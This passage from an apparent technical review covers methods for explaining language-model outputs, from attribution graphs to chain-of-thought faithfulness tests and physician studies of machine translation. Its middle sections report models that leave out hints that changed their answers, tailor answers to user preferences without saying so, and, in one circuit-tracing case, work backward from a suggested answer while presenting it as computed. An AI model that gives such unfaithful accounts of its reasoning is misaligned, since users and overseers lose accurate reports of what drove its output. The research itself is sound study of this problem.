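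### Adding up influence along a chain

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, do this with a method called CAGE. It can start from the scores of almost any existing attribution method and works on tokens or whole sentences:

1. The analyst scores the influence of every earlier token on each generated token. The scores form an attribution table, with one row for each generated token and a column for every token in the prompt and the output.
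2. CAGE clips negative scores to zero.
3. It divides each row by its sum, so that the influences on each generated token add up to 1.
4. It adds a row of zeros for each prompt token, because nothing in the text influences the prompt. The result is a square matrix, A.
5. It calculates total influence from A and reports the part that belongs to the prompt.

The matrix A describes a token influence graph, in which arrows run from earlier tokens to later ones. (Walker and Ewetz call it an attribution graph, but it differs from a circuit graph, which traces features inside the network.) With I for the identity matrix, total influence is

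Y = A(I − A)⁻¹ = A + A² + A³ + …

A contains the direct influences, A² contains the influences that pass through one generated token, A³ contains those that pass through two, and so on. The sum ends after a limited number of terms because no token can influence an earlier one. To explain a longer passage, CAGE adds the rows of Y for all the passage's tokens.

Suppose the prompt has two tokens, p1 and p2, and the model generates g1 and then g2. The influence on g1 is 0.8 from p1 and 0.2 from p2. The influence on g2 is 0.1 from p1, 0.2 from p2 and 0.7 from g1.

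| Influence on g2 | p1 | p2 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Through g1 | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 |
| Total | 0.66 | 0.34 |

Judged by direct influence alone, p2 matters twice as much as p1. Once the analyst also counts the influence that passed through g1, p1 matters almost twice as much as p2. Most earlier methods would report only the first row because they discard the scores of generated tokens.

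The result depends heavily on the row for g1. If an error in the base method changed that row to 0.5 and 0.5, the totals would be 0.45 for p1 and 0.55 for p2, and the ranking would reverse again.

### How well CAGE did

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion weights. Treating sentences as the units, they built a graph from each of five base methods and compared it with the same method's direct scores.

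The first test used arithmetic word problems with the line "Unrelated sentence." inserted between their sentences. The model wrote out its reasoning, and each method explained the final answer. An ideal explanation would divide the credit equally among the necessary sentences, so if there were four, each would get 25%. The coverage score is the fraction of necessary sentences whose credit fell within 50% of that ideal, which is between 12.5% and 37.5% in this example.

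CAGE had better coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, with a mean gain of 40%. Averaging the published scores over the four models shows where the gain came from.

| Base method | Coverage, direct influence | Coverage, CAGE | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.42 | 0.45 | 4% |
| Attention × integrated gradients | 0.36 | 0.39 | 7% |
| Context length probing | 0.41 | 0.47 | 15% |
| ReAGent | 0.25 | 0.45 | 84% |
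| Removing one sentence at a time | 0.23 | 0.43 | 90% |

CAGE helped most where the direct scores were poor. It did worse than the direct scores in three cases, all with the two methods that use gradients. Even with CAGE, an average of more than half of the necessary sentences had a share outside the accepted range.

Coverage is also a questionable test of faithfulness because it compares the explanation with how the problem should be solved. If a model guessed the answer from two of the four sentences, a faithful explanation would omit the other two and get a low score.

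Deletion tests on the prompt sentences avoid this problem. For these tests, the researchers added a dataset of questions that require combining several facts, and another in which the model had to repeat some facts from its prompt. CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons. The average improvement was 16% on the arithmetic problems and 11% on the other two datasets, although a few differences were as small as 0.001.

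A good base method can still matter more than the graph. With Llama 3 8B on the multi-fact questions, CAGE improved the deletion score of integrated gradients from 0.474 to 0.412 (lower is better), but removing one sentence at a time scored 0.341 without any graph.

### Influence that is negative or does not add up

Clipping assumes that text can only make a later token more likely. In the patient record, the note about the switch would therefore get a score of zero. Voita and colleagues had also clipped negative contributions, because the patterns looked unreasonable to them otherwise.

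Walker and Ewetz defend clipping on the practical grounds that the products of signed scores along a path can flip between positive and negative, grow very large, or cancel out. They tested clipping on 100 questions. The table shows deletion scores for graphs they built by removing one sentence at a time.

| Version | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct influence only | 0.241 | 0.179 |
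| CAGE | 0.186 | 0.139 |
| CAGE without dividing rows by their sums | 0.212 | 0.183 |
| CAGE without dividing or clipping | 0.214 | 0.180 |

Dividing each row by its sum accounts for much of the gain on the 8B model and all of it on the 14B model. Clipping makes almost no difference here. With attention × integrated gradients, the 8B model did slightly better without the division (0.346 against 0.351), although the paper says dropping either step consistently makes CAGE worse. None of the versions kept negative scores while limiting their size, so the experiment doesn't show that clipping is necessary. Walker and Ewetz leave graphs with signed influences to future work.

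Dividing by the sum also hides how large the scores were. If two prompt sentences have tiny scores of 0.001 and 0.003, they become 25% and 75%, the same percentages they could have if they had strongly determined the output. A reader can't tell that the model would have written much the same text without either sentence.

The assumption that influence adds linearly is harder to defend. When CAGE multiplies 0.7 by 0.8, it assumes that the part of g1 that influenced g2 came from p1 and p2 in the same proportions as g1 as a whole. Suppose p1 gives a patient's warfarin dose and p2 gives the month the patient started it. The model first writes "Warfarin 5 mg daily since March" (g1) and then "Six-month review due in September" (g2). The second sentence depends only on the date in the first, so all of the influence through g1 should go to p2, for a total of 0.9. CAGE would give p2 0.34 and rank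 the dose first.

Working with tokens would reduce this error because the date and the dose would have separate rows, but the published tests used sentences. Linear addition also misses joint effects, as LIME's weighted sum does. Walker and Ewetz present CAGE as a simplified account of how influence spreads and do not claim it describes the network's actual computation.

### Better scores for a single step

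A graph can be only as good as the scores in it, and two methods from 2026 try to improve these. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, combine three measurements of how an earlier token i affects the next token:

- Mᵢ follows attention backwards through the layers from the predicted token, taking into account how much information each step carries. The values add up to 1 over all tokens.
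- Sᵢ measures curvature, or how quickly the gradient itself changes as the token's representation changes. The name refers to the Hessian, the matrix of these second derivatives.
- Kᵢ measures how far the probabilities of all possible next tokens shift when the analyst masks token i.

The score is Mᵢ × (0.5 Sᵢ + 0.5 Kᵢ), so a token that attention does not connect to the prediction scores zero, whatever its values of Sᵢ and Kᵢ.

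Pramanik and colleagues include curvature to deal with misleading zero gradients, which integrated gradients was also meant to address. Their example is a unit that outputs max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2). At x₁ = x₂ = 0, its gradient is zero, but raising x₁ to 2.1 gives an output of 0.1. However, the curvature at that point is also zero, so only masking could reveal the influence. Curvature does help where a score peaks, because the gradient there is zero but the score falls on either side.

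The researchers tested HETA on four models, the largest being Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights. Its lead depended greatly on the test. These figures are for GPT-J, a 6-billion-weight model, on texts in which unrelated sentences separate a pair such as "Japan" and "Tokyo". Soft-NC alters the input by an amount that depends on the attribution scores, while the other column gives results from an ordinary deletion test. Higher scores are better on both.

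| Method | Soft-NC | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.87 | 0.52 |
| Attention alone | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| ContextCite | 1.42 | 0.54 |
| ReAGent | 1.68 | 0.57 |
| GiLOT, a 2024 method | not reported | 0.59 |
| HETA | 10.3 | 0.60 |

HETA scored more than five times as high as any other method in the table on Soft-NC, but it barely beat GiLOT in the deletion test. Soft-NC depends on the size of the scores a method assigns as well as their order, so part of HETA's lead may come from how it scales them.

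Another test is hard to interpret. The researchers joined part of a story to a science passage that answered a question, and checked whether each method credited the passage. GPT-4o and GPT-5 marked the relevant words, and two experts who checked 200 examples mostly agreed with them. The score is the credit given to the marked words minus the credit given to the story. The credit adds up to 1, so by this definition the score cannot exceed 1, but the paper reports scores of 4.25 to 5.10 for HETA.

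The best evidence for HETA comes from an experiment in which the researchers replaced the information flowing inside the network from individual tokens to the prediction, then measured how far the correct answer's probability fell. On GPT-J, HETA's ranking correlated with these effects at 0.78, compared with 0.49 for attention alone and 0.41 for gradients. On the 70-billion-weight Llama model, HETA's correlation was 0.75.

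HETA requires a lot of computation. On GPT-J, explaining 1,000 inputs of 2,048 tokens took 1,280 seconds on one data-center processor, or 610 seconds with approximations that lost little accuracy. For the 70-billion-weight model, the researchers calculated curvature in only the last six layers and reported 1,180 seconds for 500 inputs, about 2.4 seconds each.

That last figure is hard to reconcile with the described method, which masks each token in turn and reruns the model each time. One run of a model that size on 2,048 tokens takes about 290 trillion operations, or roughly a second on the processor. Two thousand runs would take far longer than 2.4 seconds, even if the software reused some of the work. The reported time probably leaves out part of the masking, so a hospital should not use it to budget for HETA.

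Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, go in the opposite direction and make the calculation as cheap as possible. Just before a model chooses a token, it summarizes everything it has read in a list of numbers, y. The Jacobian Jᵢ is a table of how each number in y changes when token i changes slightly. The analyst chooses a direction v in which to measure the change, and the score is the length of vᵀJᵢ. There are three standard directions:

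- Semantic Scope measures the effect on the score of one particular token.
- Fisher Scope uses the direction that most changes the probabilities of all tokens together.
- Temperature Scope measures the effect on the model's confidence.

Fisher Scope is useful when several next words would be acceptable, as in a loose translation, because the analyst doesn't have to pick one. The same scheme can handle a contrastive question if v is the difference between the directions for "warfarin" and "apixaban". But the length of vᵀJᵢ is never negative, so the score would not show which of the two drugs a sentence favored. HETA's scores are never negative either.

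All three Scopes need only one backward pass through the network. In one example this took 0.027 seconds on a workstation graphics card, less than the 0.069 seconds the model needed to make the prediction.

Liu and colleagues ran deletion tests on six models with 1 to 4 billion weights, using a word-prediction task and German-to-English translation. The best Scope did significantly better than the best conventional method in 10 of 12 comparisons. One comparison was inconclusive, and integrated gradients did better in the other. The margins were mostly small. On the word-prediction task with the smallest Llama model, the two best Scopes scored −1.32, the best conventional method −1.28 and random deletion −0.26 (lower is better). Choosing the best of three Scopes after seeing the results gave the Scopes a slight advantage.

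Jacobian Scopes assume that small changes predict the effect of large ones. The deletion results suggest that this assumption works reasonably well for ranking tokens in small models, but the method would miss an influence that appears only after a large change, like the one in HETA's example.

### Long reasoning outputs

A model that reasons before it answers may write hundreds of sentences, so by the end most of the text it reads is its own. Among these methods, only CAGE traces influence back through that text to the prompt. HETA and Jacobian Scopes can score how much earlier generated tokens affect the next one, and HETA can add up its scores over a longer answer, but neither traces what influenced those earlier tokens.

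CAGE's results show that, for short chains of reasoning in small open models, counting indirect as well as direct influence better predicts which prompt sentences the output depends on. The deletion tests removed only prompt sentences, so they did not check the individual links between generated sentences. An engineer could check a link by changing "since March" to "since June" in the model's reasoning and letting the model continue. If the review date moves from September to December, the model used that sentence.

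Errors in the links also matter more as chains get longer. If each step in a chain of 20 passes on 95% of its influence but the base method measures 90%, CAGE will calculate that 12% of the influence reaches the end, when the true figure is 36%. The arithmetic problems and multi-fact questions were too short to show how serious this is in practice.

The largest model in any of these papers had 70 billion weights, and the experiments on it explained single predictions instead of long chains of reasoning. CAGE's main tests used models with up to 8 billion weights, and a small additional test used one with 14 billion. None of the papers tested a current frontier model, so it is unknown whether their rankings would hold for one.

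Computing time alone would not rule out such a test. If the record had 40 sentences and the reasoning text had 1,000, an engineer could remove each sentence once and measure the effect on everything after it, which would take about 1,040 runs on a long text. The resulting graph could have more than 500,000 links, so the engineer would have to show only the strongest. Outsiders would also need the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

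## Experiments on the reasons a model gives for its own output

Attribution tools give a doctor scores to interpret, but a language model can also write out its reasons in plain English, which a classifier that returns only a label cannot do. A doctor who questions the line "Takes warfarin 5 mg daily" could ask the model why it wrote that, and it might reply, "The admission note lists warfarin 5 mg daily as a current medicine." Such self-explanations require no access to the model's internals and no altered copies of the record. But the reply is also generated text, and the model may have produced it by a quite different process from the one that produced the original line.

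### Reasons before and after the answer

In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model generates its reasoning steps c from the prompt x, then generates the answer y from x and c. For a post-hoc rationale, the model first generates y from x, then generates an explanation e from x and y.

A rationale written after the answer can't have influenced it. The rationale may still be accurate if the same part of the record led to both, but nothing guarantees this. Reasoning written before the answer is part of the generated prefix, so it can influence the answer. But the answer also depends directly on the prompt, so the reasoning may have no effect, or may lead to an answer that something else in the prompt had already determined.

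Either kind of explanation can look convincing, because models learn from explanations that people wrote. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that a model learns to explain a task by imitating such explanations, but learns to do the task by a different process. Its explanation may therefore describe how a person would do the task rather than how the model did it.

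Researchers often treat chain-of-thought reasoning as an explanation. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain-of-thought reasoning also presented it as a way to interpret the model. The share was higher among papers on medicine (16 of 42) and autonomous systems (17 of 27).

### The hint experiment

Turpin and colleagues introduced the best-known test of self-explanations in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they gave the model example multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position on a new question, even when it was wrong. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks, and the written reasoning never mentioned the position.

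Most later versions plant an explicit hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe a typical procedure:

1. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question and records the model's answer, say B.
2. The researcher picks another option at random, say C, and asks again with the sentence "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C" added.
3. If the model does not switch to C, the researcher sets the case aside.
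4. If it does switch, a second model reads the new reasoning and judges whether it mentions the hint.
5. The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint.

If 40 of 100 answers switch to the hinted option and the reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of those 40, the rate is 25%. The 60 answers that didn't switch are not counted.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so length doesn't indicate that an account is complete.

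These rates show only that the reasoning left out something that changed the answer, not that the steps it did include were false. The test is also easiest to run on multiple-choice questions, where it is clear whether the answer has changed. With a patient summary, the researcher would first have to decide which of many small changes in wording count.

### Measurements from 2026

Young used the same six kinds of hint on 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each kind, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed 10,276 answers, or about 29% of those given with a hint. When a hint changed its answer, ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint 39.7% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so 89.9% of the time. The low rates from 2025 therefore don't apply to reasoning models in general.

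Acknowledgment rates also varied with the kind of hint. Models were least likely to acknowledge a hint that presented an answer as their own earlier one (35.5%), and next least likely to acknowledge one that gave the user's opinion (53.9%). A user's opinion could easily act as a hint in a hospital. A doctor who types "I think she's still on warfarin, please list her medicines" has given the model a hint, but the model may cite only the admission note when it gives its reasons.

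The rates depend on the method used to judge the reasoning. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases by three methods, the overall rate varied by 12.9 percentage points. This variation is too small to explain the gap between the best and worst models, but large enough to make small differences between models meaningless.

Young also searched for keywords and found signs that the model acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers. Young infers that models recognize the hint's influence and then suppress it. The counts don't establish that, because a text can mention a hint without saying that it influenced the answer, and a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning. The counts still matter to a doctor who sees only the final answer.

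Whether a model acknowledges a hint may also depend on whether the hint is right. Young describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2%. Silence about a helpful hint is harder to interpret, since the model might have found the right answer without the hint.

Language models increasingly use software tools to look things up, so a cue may appear in a retrieved document instead of in the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, using 15 downloadable models with up to 1.6 trillion weights. The prompts asked about matters such as a county vote on resettling refugees, and included cues about the user's preferences, for example that the user was liberal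 or conservative. The cue was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference.

The researchers counted the reasoning as faithful only if it stated a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, a stricter standard than mentioning the cue. All 15 models met this standard less often when the cue came from a tool than when the same text was in the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. All 15 also met it less often with raw material than with a summary. An instruction to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between tool and user message in seven models, but in some cases only because the models met the standard less often for cues in the user's message.

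Part of that gap may come from how the researchers counted. They included only questions on which the model had taken no firm position without the cue. But each preference had just two sides, so some answers must have matched the user's side by chance. In those cases the model had not followed the cue, so leaving it out of the reasoning was not unfaithful. If models ignore tool results more often than user messages, chance matches would make the reasoning look less faithful for tools. The result is still worrying for hospitals, because software that retrieves notes from a patient's record also delivers them as raw tool output.

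The hint experiment also works only if hints can change a model's answers, and Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that it will become less useful as models improve. They quote the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic described its tests of the model and stated that the company had no viable evaluation dedicated to the faithfulness of reasoning. The newer experiments suggest that models are not yet generally resistant to hints, since Young's hints changed thousands of answers.

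### Predicting the model from its reasons

Mayne and colleagues propose a test that doesn't depend on misleading the model. If an explanation is faithful, it should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. Suppose a model decides that a 62-year-old patient probably has heart disease and gives age as the main reason. An observer who reads this should be better able to predict the model's answer for an otherwise identical 45-year-old patient.

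The observers in the experiment were five other language models. Each saw a question and the tested model's answer, and predicted its answer to a second question in which at most two details usually differed. They did this once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

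Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. They measured the gain from an explanation as the percentage by which it reduces errors, so raising accuracy from 70% to 79% is a gain of 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%. Explanations raised accuracy for every model, by 4 to 11 percentage points, which corresponds to gains of 11% to 37%. The average gain was highest on diabetes cases (43%) and lowest on moral dilemmas (6%).

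Depending on the model, though, 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women. Its stated reason was the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve.

Some of the gain could come from any sensible explanation, whichever model wrote it. To check, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer.

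| Model family | Gain from own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, a model's own explanation helped observers more than an outsider's did. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacks. However, an outsider's explanation provided about 90% of the benefit, so observers were helped mostly by a good account of the problem, not by inside information about the model. All the questions had two possible answers, and the researchers regard extending the test to free text as an open problem.

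Hong and Roth used a similar test in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026) to compare self-explanations with attributions. They took 1,204 pairs of questions, with both questions in a pair about the same Wikipedia passage, from a dataset that includes questions the passage cannot answer. Three language models answered the questions. A judge, GPT-5-mini, saw the passage, the first question and a model's answer to it, and predicted that model's answer to the second question, with and without an explanation of the first answer.

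The attributions came from MExGen, the perturbation method by Monteiro Paes and colleagues. Hong and Roth turned its scores into sentences with fixed templates, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", or had GPT-4o-mini put them into more fluent prose. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

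| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Top-ranked sentence, in a template | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Top-ranked sentence and tokens, in a template | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Rationale written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Top-ranked evidence, in fluent prose | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Top-ranked tokens, in a template | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

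Reasoning written before the answer helped most, with an average gain of 21.5 points. A single sentence chosen by the attribution method gave an average gain of 13.8 points, several times the gain from a rationale written after the answer, and the top three sentences gave 16.9. Isolated words did not help, which is a problem for displays that highlight single tokens.

The reasoning may have helped without revealing how the model works. Hong and Roth also gave the judge one model's reasoning and had it predict a different model's answers. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points when the judge predicted Llama's answers and an average of 18.2 when it predicted those of the other two models, so about three-quarters of the gain was not specific to Llama. In one of their examples, the second question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning includes the statement that the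 passage does not mention that office. The judge could get the answer from this statement without learning anything about the model.

To address such leaks, Hong and Roth trained a small model to imitate each of the three, with and without the explanations as extra training material. Only reasoning written beforehand consistently helped. Attributions, which had helped the judge, did not reliably help in this second test.

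The results also depended too much on how an attribution was worded. Adding the top-ranked tokens to the top-ranked sentence reduced the gain, even though the judge still had all the same information, and rewriting the evidence in fluent prose removed most of the gain. The comparison is therefore partly between ways of presenting evidence. It also covers only three small models and short answers about a given passage, so it doesn't show which kind of explanation would work better for a discharge summary.

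### Evidence from inside the network

Prediction tests compare explanations with what a model does. Researchers with access to the network can compare them with how it does it. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* introduced a method that produces a circuit graph, which, unlike a token influence graph, shows how features inside the network influence one another and the output. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that often corresponds to something a person can name, such as "Texas" or "a word that rhymes with 'grab it'". Lindsey and colleagues used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku as follows:

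1. They trained a replacement model in which 30 million features stand in for parts of the network that are hard to interpret.
2. They ran it on a prompt, copying from the original model the attention patterns that control how information moves between tokens. They added error terms wherever the two models differed.
3. They drew each active feature as a point and each influence as an arrow, and removed everything that contributed little to the output.
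4. They named the remaining features by looking at other texts that activate them, and grouped those with related meanings.
5. They suppressed a group of features in the original model and checked whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

The last step is essential because the graph describes the replacement model, which only approximates the original. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph showed "Dallas" activating "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together leading to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, the model wrote "Sacramento".

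One of their prompts described a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. It asked which one other symptom a doctor should ask about. Claude's answer was visual disturbances, and it then wrote that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

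The graph matched this rationale. Features for the pregnancy and the symptoms activated features for preeclampsia, although the word was not in the prompt. The preeclampsia features then activated features for other symptoms of the condition. Pregnancy contributed most, followed by blood pressure. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders were also active. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a symptom of those disorders.

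In the addition case, Claude's written explanation of its method was wrong. It correctly answered 95 when asked for 36 + 59. When the researchers asked how it had got there, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method is valid, but the graph showed that the network had instead run two calculations in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92, the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5, and together they gave 95.

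A harder calculation shows what may happen inside the network during a hint experiment. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that a person had got 4 as the final answer. Claude can't calculate that cosine directly. In the graph, it worked backwards from 4 to find that the cosine had to be 0.8, then wrote 0.8 as if it had calculated it. When the researchers changed the hint, the reasoning changed to reach the new answer. On an easier problem, which required the square root of 0.64, the reasoning matched the graph and Claude kept to the correct result whatever the hint.

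The method has so far been too limited to check explanations routinely. Lindsey and colleagues report that it gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that understanding the graph for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human work. The graph also treats the attention patterns as given, so it could show that the model drew on the admission note but not why it attended to that note instead of the later one, which is the main question about the warfarin error.

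Lindsey and colleagues hoped researchers might find internal signs of unfaithful reasoning that hold across many prompts, so that software could detect it without someone studying each graph. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) aims to detect unfaithful reasoning from the model's computation, and it cites other work from the same year that checks reasoning using the network's computational graph.

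### Whether written reasoning is an explanation

Barez and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They call it faithful only if the steps are sound, the answer depends on them, and they disclose everything relevant that led to the answer. A model that uses a hint without mentioning it violates the last condition. Calculations can violate the first two. For example, a model may calculate that the long side of a triangle is 16, then use the correct value, 13, in the next step without comment. Following the written steps would give a different answer from the model's.

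The demand for soundness is questionable, because it mixes how good the reasoning is with how accurately it is reported. Suppose a model put warfarin on the list because it gives more weight to the first note in a record, and its reasoning stated this. The reasoning would be medically unsound but still what an engineer needs. It would be faithful under Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, though Barez and colleagues would have to call it unfaithful.

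Zaman and Srivastava object instead to how researchers interpret a missing hint. A network does many calculations in parallel, so any account in sentences must leave things out. They argue that reasoning which omits the hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. They first repeated the hint experiment on three small models and got the usual result, with at least 80% of the reasoning texts omitting the hint. They then applied other tests to the texts that omitted it.

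In one test, researchers used further training to make a model unlearn a single reasoning step, then checked whether its answer changed. For one Llama model, at least half of the reasoning texts they could test contained a step whose unlearning changed the answer. Another test replaced the whole reasoning text with three dots. For two of the three models, the answer usually stayed the same, which suggests that those models hadn't needed the reasoning.

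Zaman and Srivastava also sampled the reasoning repeatedly. With the Stanford professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned it rose to nearly 90% for a small Gemma model. They argue that truly unfaithful reasoning would never mention the hint, so they take the rise as a sign that the reasoning is incomplete. But more attempts raise the chance of at least one mention unless that chance is zero to begin with. If each attempt had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 independent attempts would be enough to reach about 90%, but a doctor reads only one explanation. For hints hidden in metadata or marked by black squares, extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention.

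Zaman and Srivastava's best argument is that a hint can affect the answer through the reasoning even when the reasoning doesn't mention it. They separated the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the changed reasoning, and found that the reasoning could carry part of the influence. So the reasoning was not always made up after the answer was settled. The published version of their paper, which also tests reasoning models, keeps this conclusion. This finding makes the reasoning more useful to an engineer tracing an error, but a doctor reading it still wouldn't learn about the hint.

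Other defenders of written reasoning make weaker claims for it. The forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes the 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues as a test of a naive picture in which the question leads to the reasoning and the reasoning leads to the answer. That picture is false, but the reasoning can still be one of several influences on the answer. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, asks whether incomplete reasoning can still give developers enough information to monitor a model in practice. METR's experiments suggested that it might.

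The case for relying on written reasoning is strongest when the model can't do the task without it. A model does a limited amount of calculation for each token. If a task needs more than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so the text must contain information that the answer depends on. For example, a model may need to write down each number when it works out a dose from a patient's weight, adjusts it for kidney function and converts it into tablets. A pharmacist can then check the numbers, and changing one should change the result.

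Researchers can test whether the reasoning plays this role by altering it. Young describes experiments from 2023 in which Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short, inserted mistakes and rephrased it. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also inserts errors and checks whether they affect what the model writes next. As its title indicates, it links the reasoning's causal role to task difficulty.

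Another approach makes the answer depend on the written steps by design. In a method by Lyu and colleagues, which Young also describes, the model translates a question into a short program, and ordinary software runs the program to get the answer. The program is therefore a faithful account of how the software got the answer, but it doesn't explain why the model wrote that program. The method doesn't work for tasks that nobody can express as a program, which include most writing.

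A model can make the warfarin error without any written reasoning, by copying "warfarin 5 mg daily" from a note, so the reasons it gives may have had no effect on what it wrote. If it wrote that the admission note lists warfarin, the doctor could confirm this in the record but still not know why the model did not use the later note.

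## Experiments with people who use the explanations

A doctor who reads "Takes warfarin 5 mg daily" in a summary has to decide whether to rely on that line. Even a faithful explanation helps with this decision only if it leads doctors to accept more of the correct lines or reject more of the false ones. Researchers can measure this by giving people a mixture of correct and false outputs, with and without explanations.

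### Appropriate reliance

*Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) defines appropriate reliance as accepting an AI system's correct advice and rejecting its incorrect advice. Over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice.

Suppose a doctor checks 100 generated medicine lists, ten of which contain a dangerous error. The table gives invented results for three situations.

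| Explanations | Correct lists accepted (of 90) | Wrong lists accepted (of 10) | All lists accepted | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 5 | 77 | 77 |
| Make every list look convincing | 81 | 9 | 90 | 82 |
| Reveal most errors | 88 | 2 | 90 | 96 |

With either kind of explanation, the doctor accepts 90 lists instead of 77, so the hospital can't tell from a rise in trust which kind it has bought. With the convincing explanations, the doctor makes more right decisions overall but accepts nine of the ten dangerous lists instead of five. Researchers therefore have to report results for correct and wrong outputs separately.

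Some experiments measure people's preferences or predictions rather than their decisions. Monteiro Paes and colleagues asked practitioners which highlights they preferred. Yin and Neubig had people predict which of two words a model would choose, which tests whether an explanation conveys the model's behavior. But a doctor could correctly predict that the model will write "warfarin" without knowing that the patient has stopped taking it.

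### Physicians and translated discharge instructions

The study closest to a safety-critical use of generated text concerns emergency patients who don't speak their doctor's language. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) took 28 sentences from real discharge instructions and translated them into Chinese with Google Translate. Three bilingual physicians judged 13 of the translations inadequate and rated 9 of the 28 as posing at least a moderate clinical risk. Then 65 physicians who knew no Chinese decided whether they would give each translation to a patient.

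The physicians first judged every sentence without help, then again with one of two aids. Thirty of them saw a label for whether the translation kept all, most or only some of the meaning. The label came from a quality estimation model, which scores a translation without a correct one to compare it with. The other 35 saw a back-translation, in which Google Translate had turned the Chinese back into English.

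The main measure was confidence-weighted accuracy. Physicians rated their confidence c in each decision from 1 to 5. A correct decision added c/5 to the score and an incorrect one subtracted c/5, so confident errors lowered the score most. The final score is the average over all sentences multiplied by 100, and ranges from −100 to 100. Quality labels raised it from 11.2 to 19.6. Back-translation hardly changed it (from 7.9 to 8.6).

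For dangerous translations the result was the reverse. The table gives the percentage of physicians who decided correctly on five of the sentences.

| Subject of the sentence | Clinical risk of the translation | Back-translation | Quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis and drug plan | Life-threatening | 97 | 80 |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94 | 53 |
| Surgeons drained the patient's knee | High | 91 | 37 |
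| Drinking enough fluids | Moderate | 89 | 40 |
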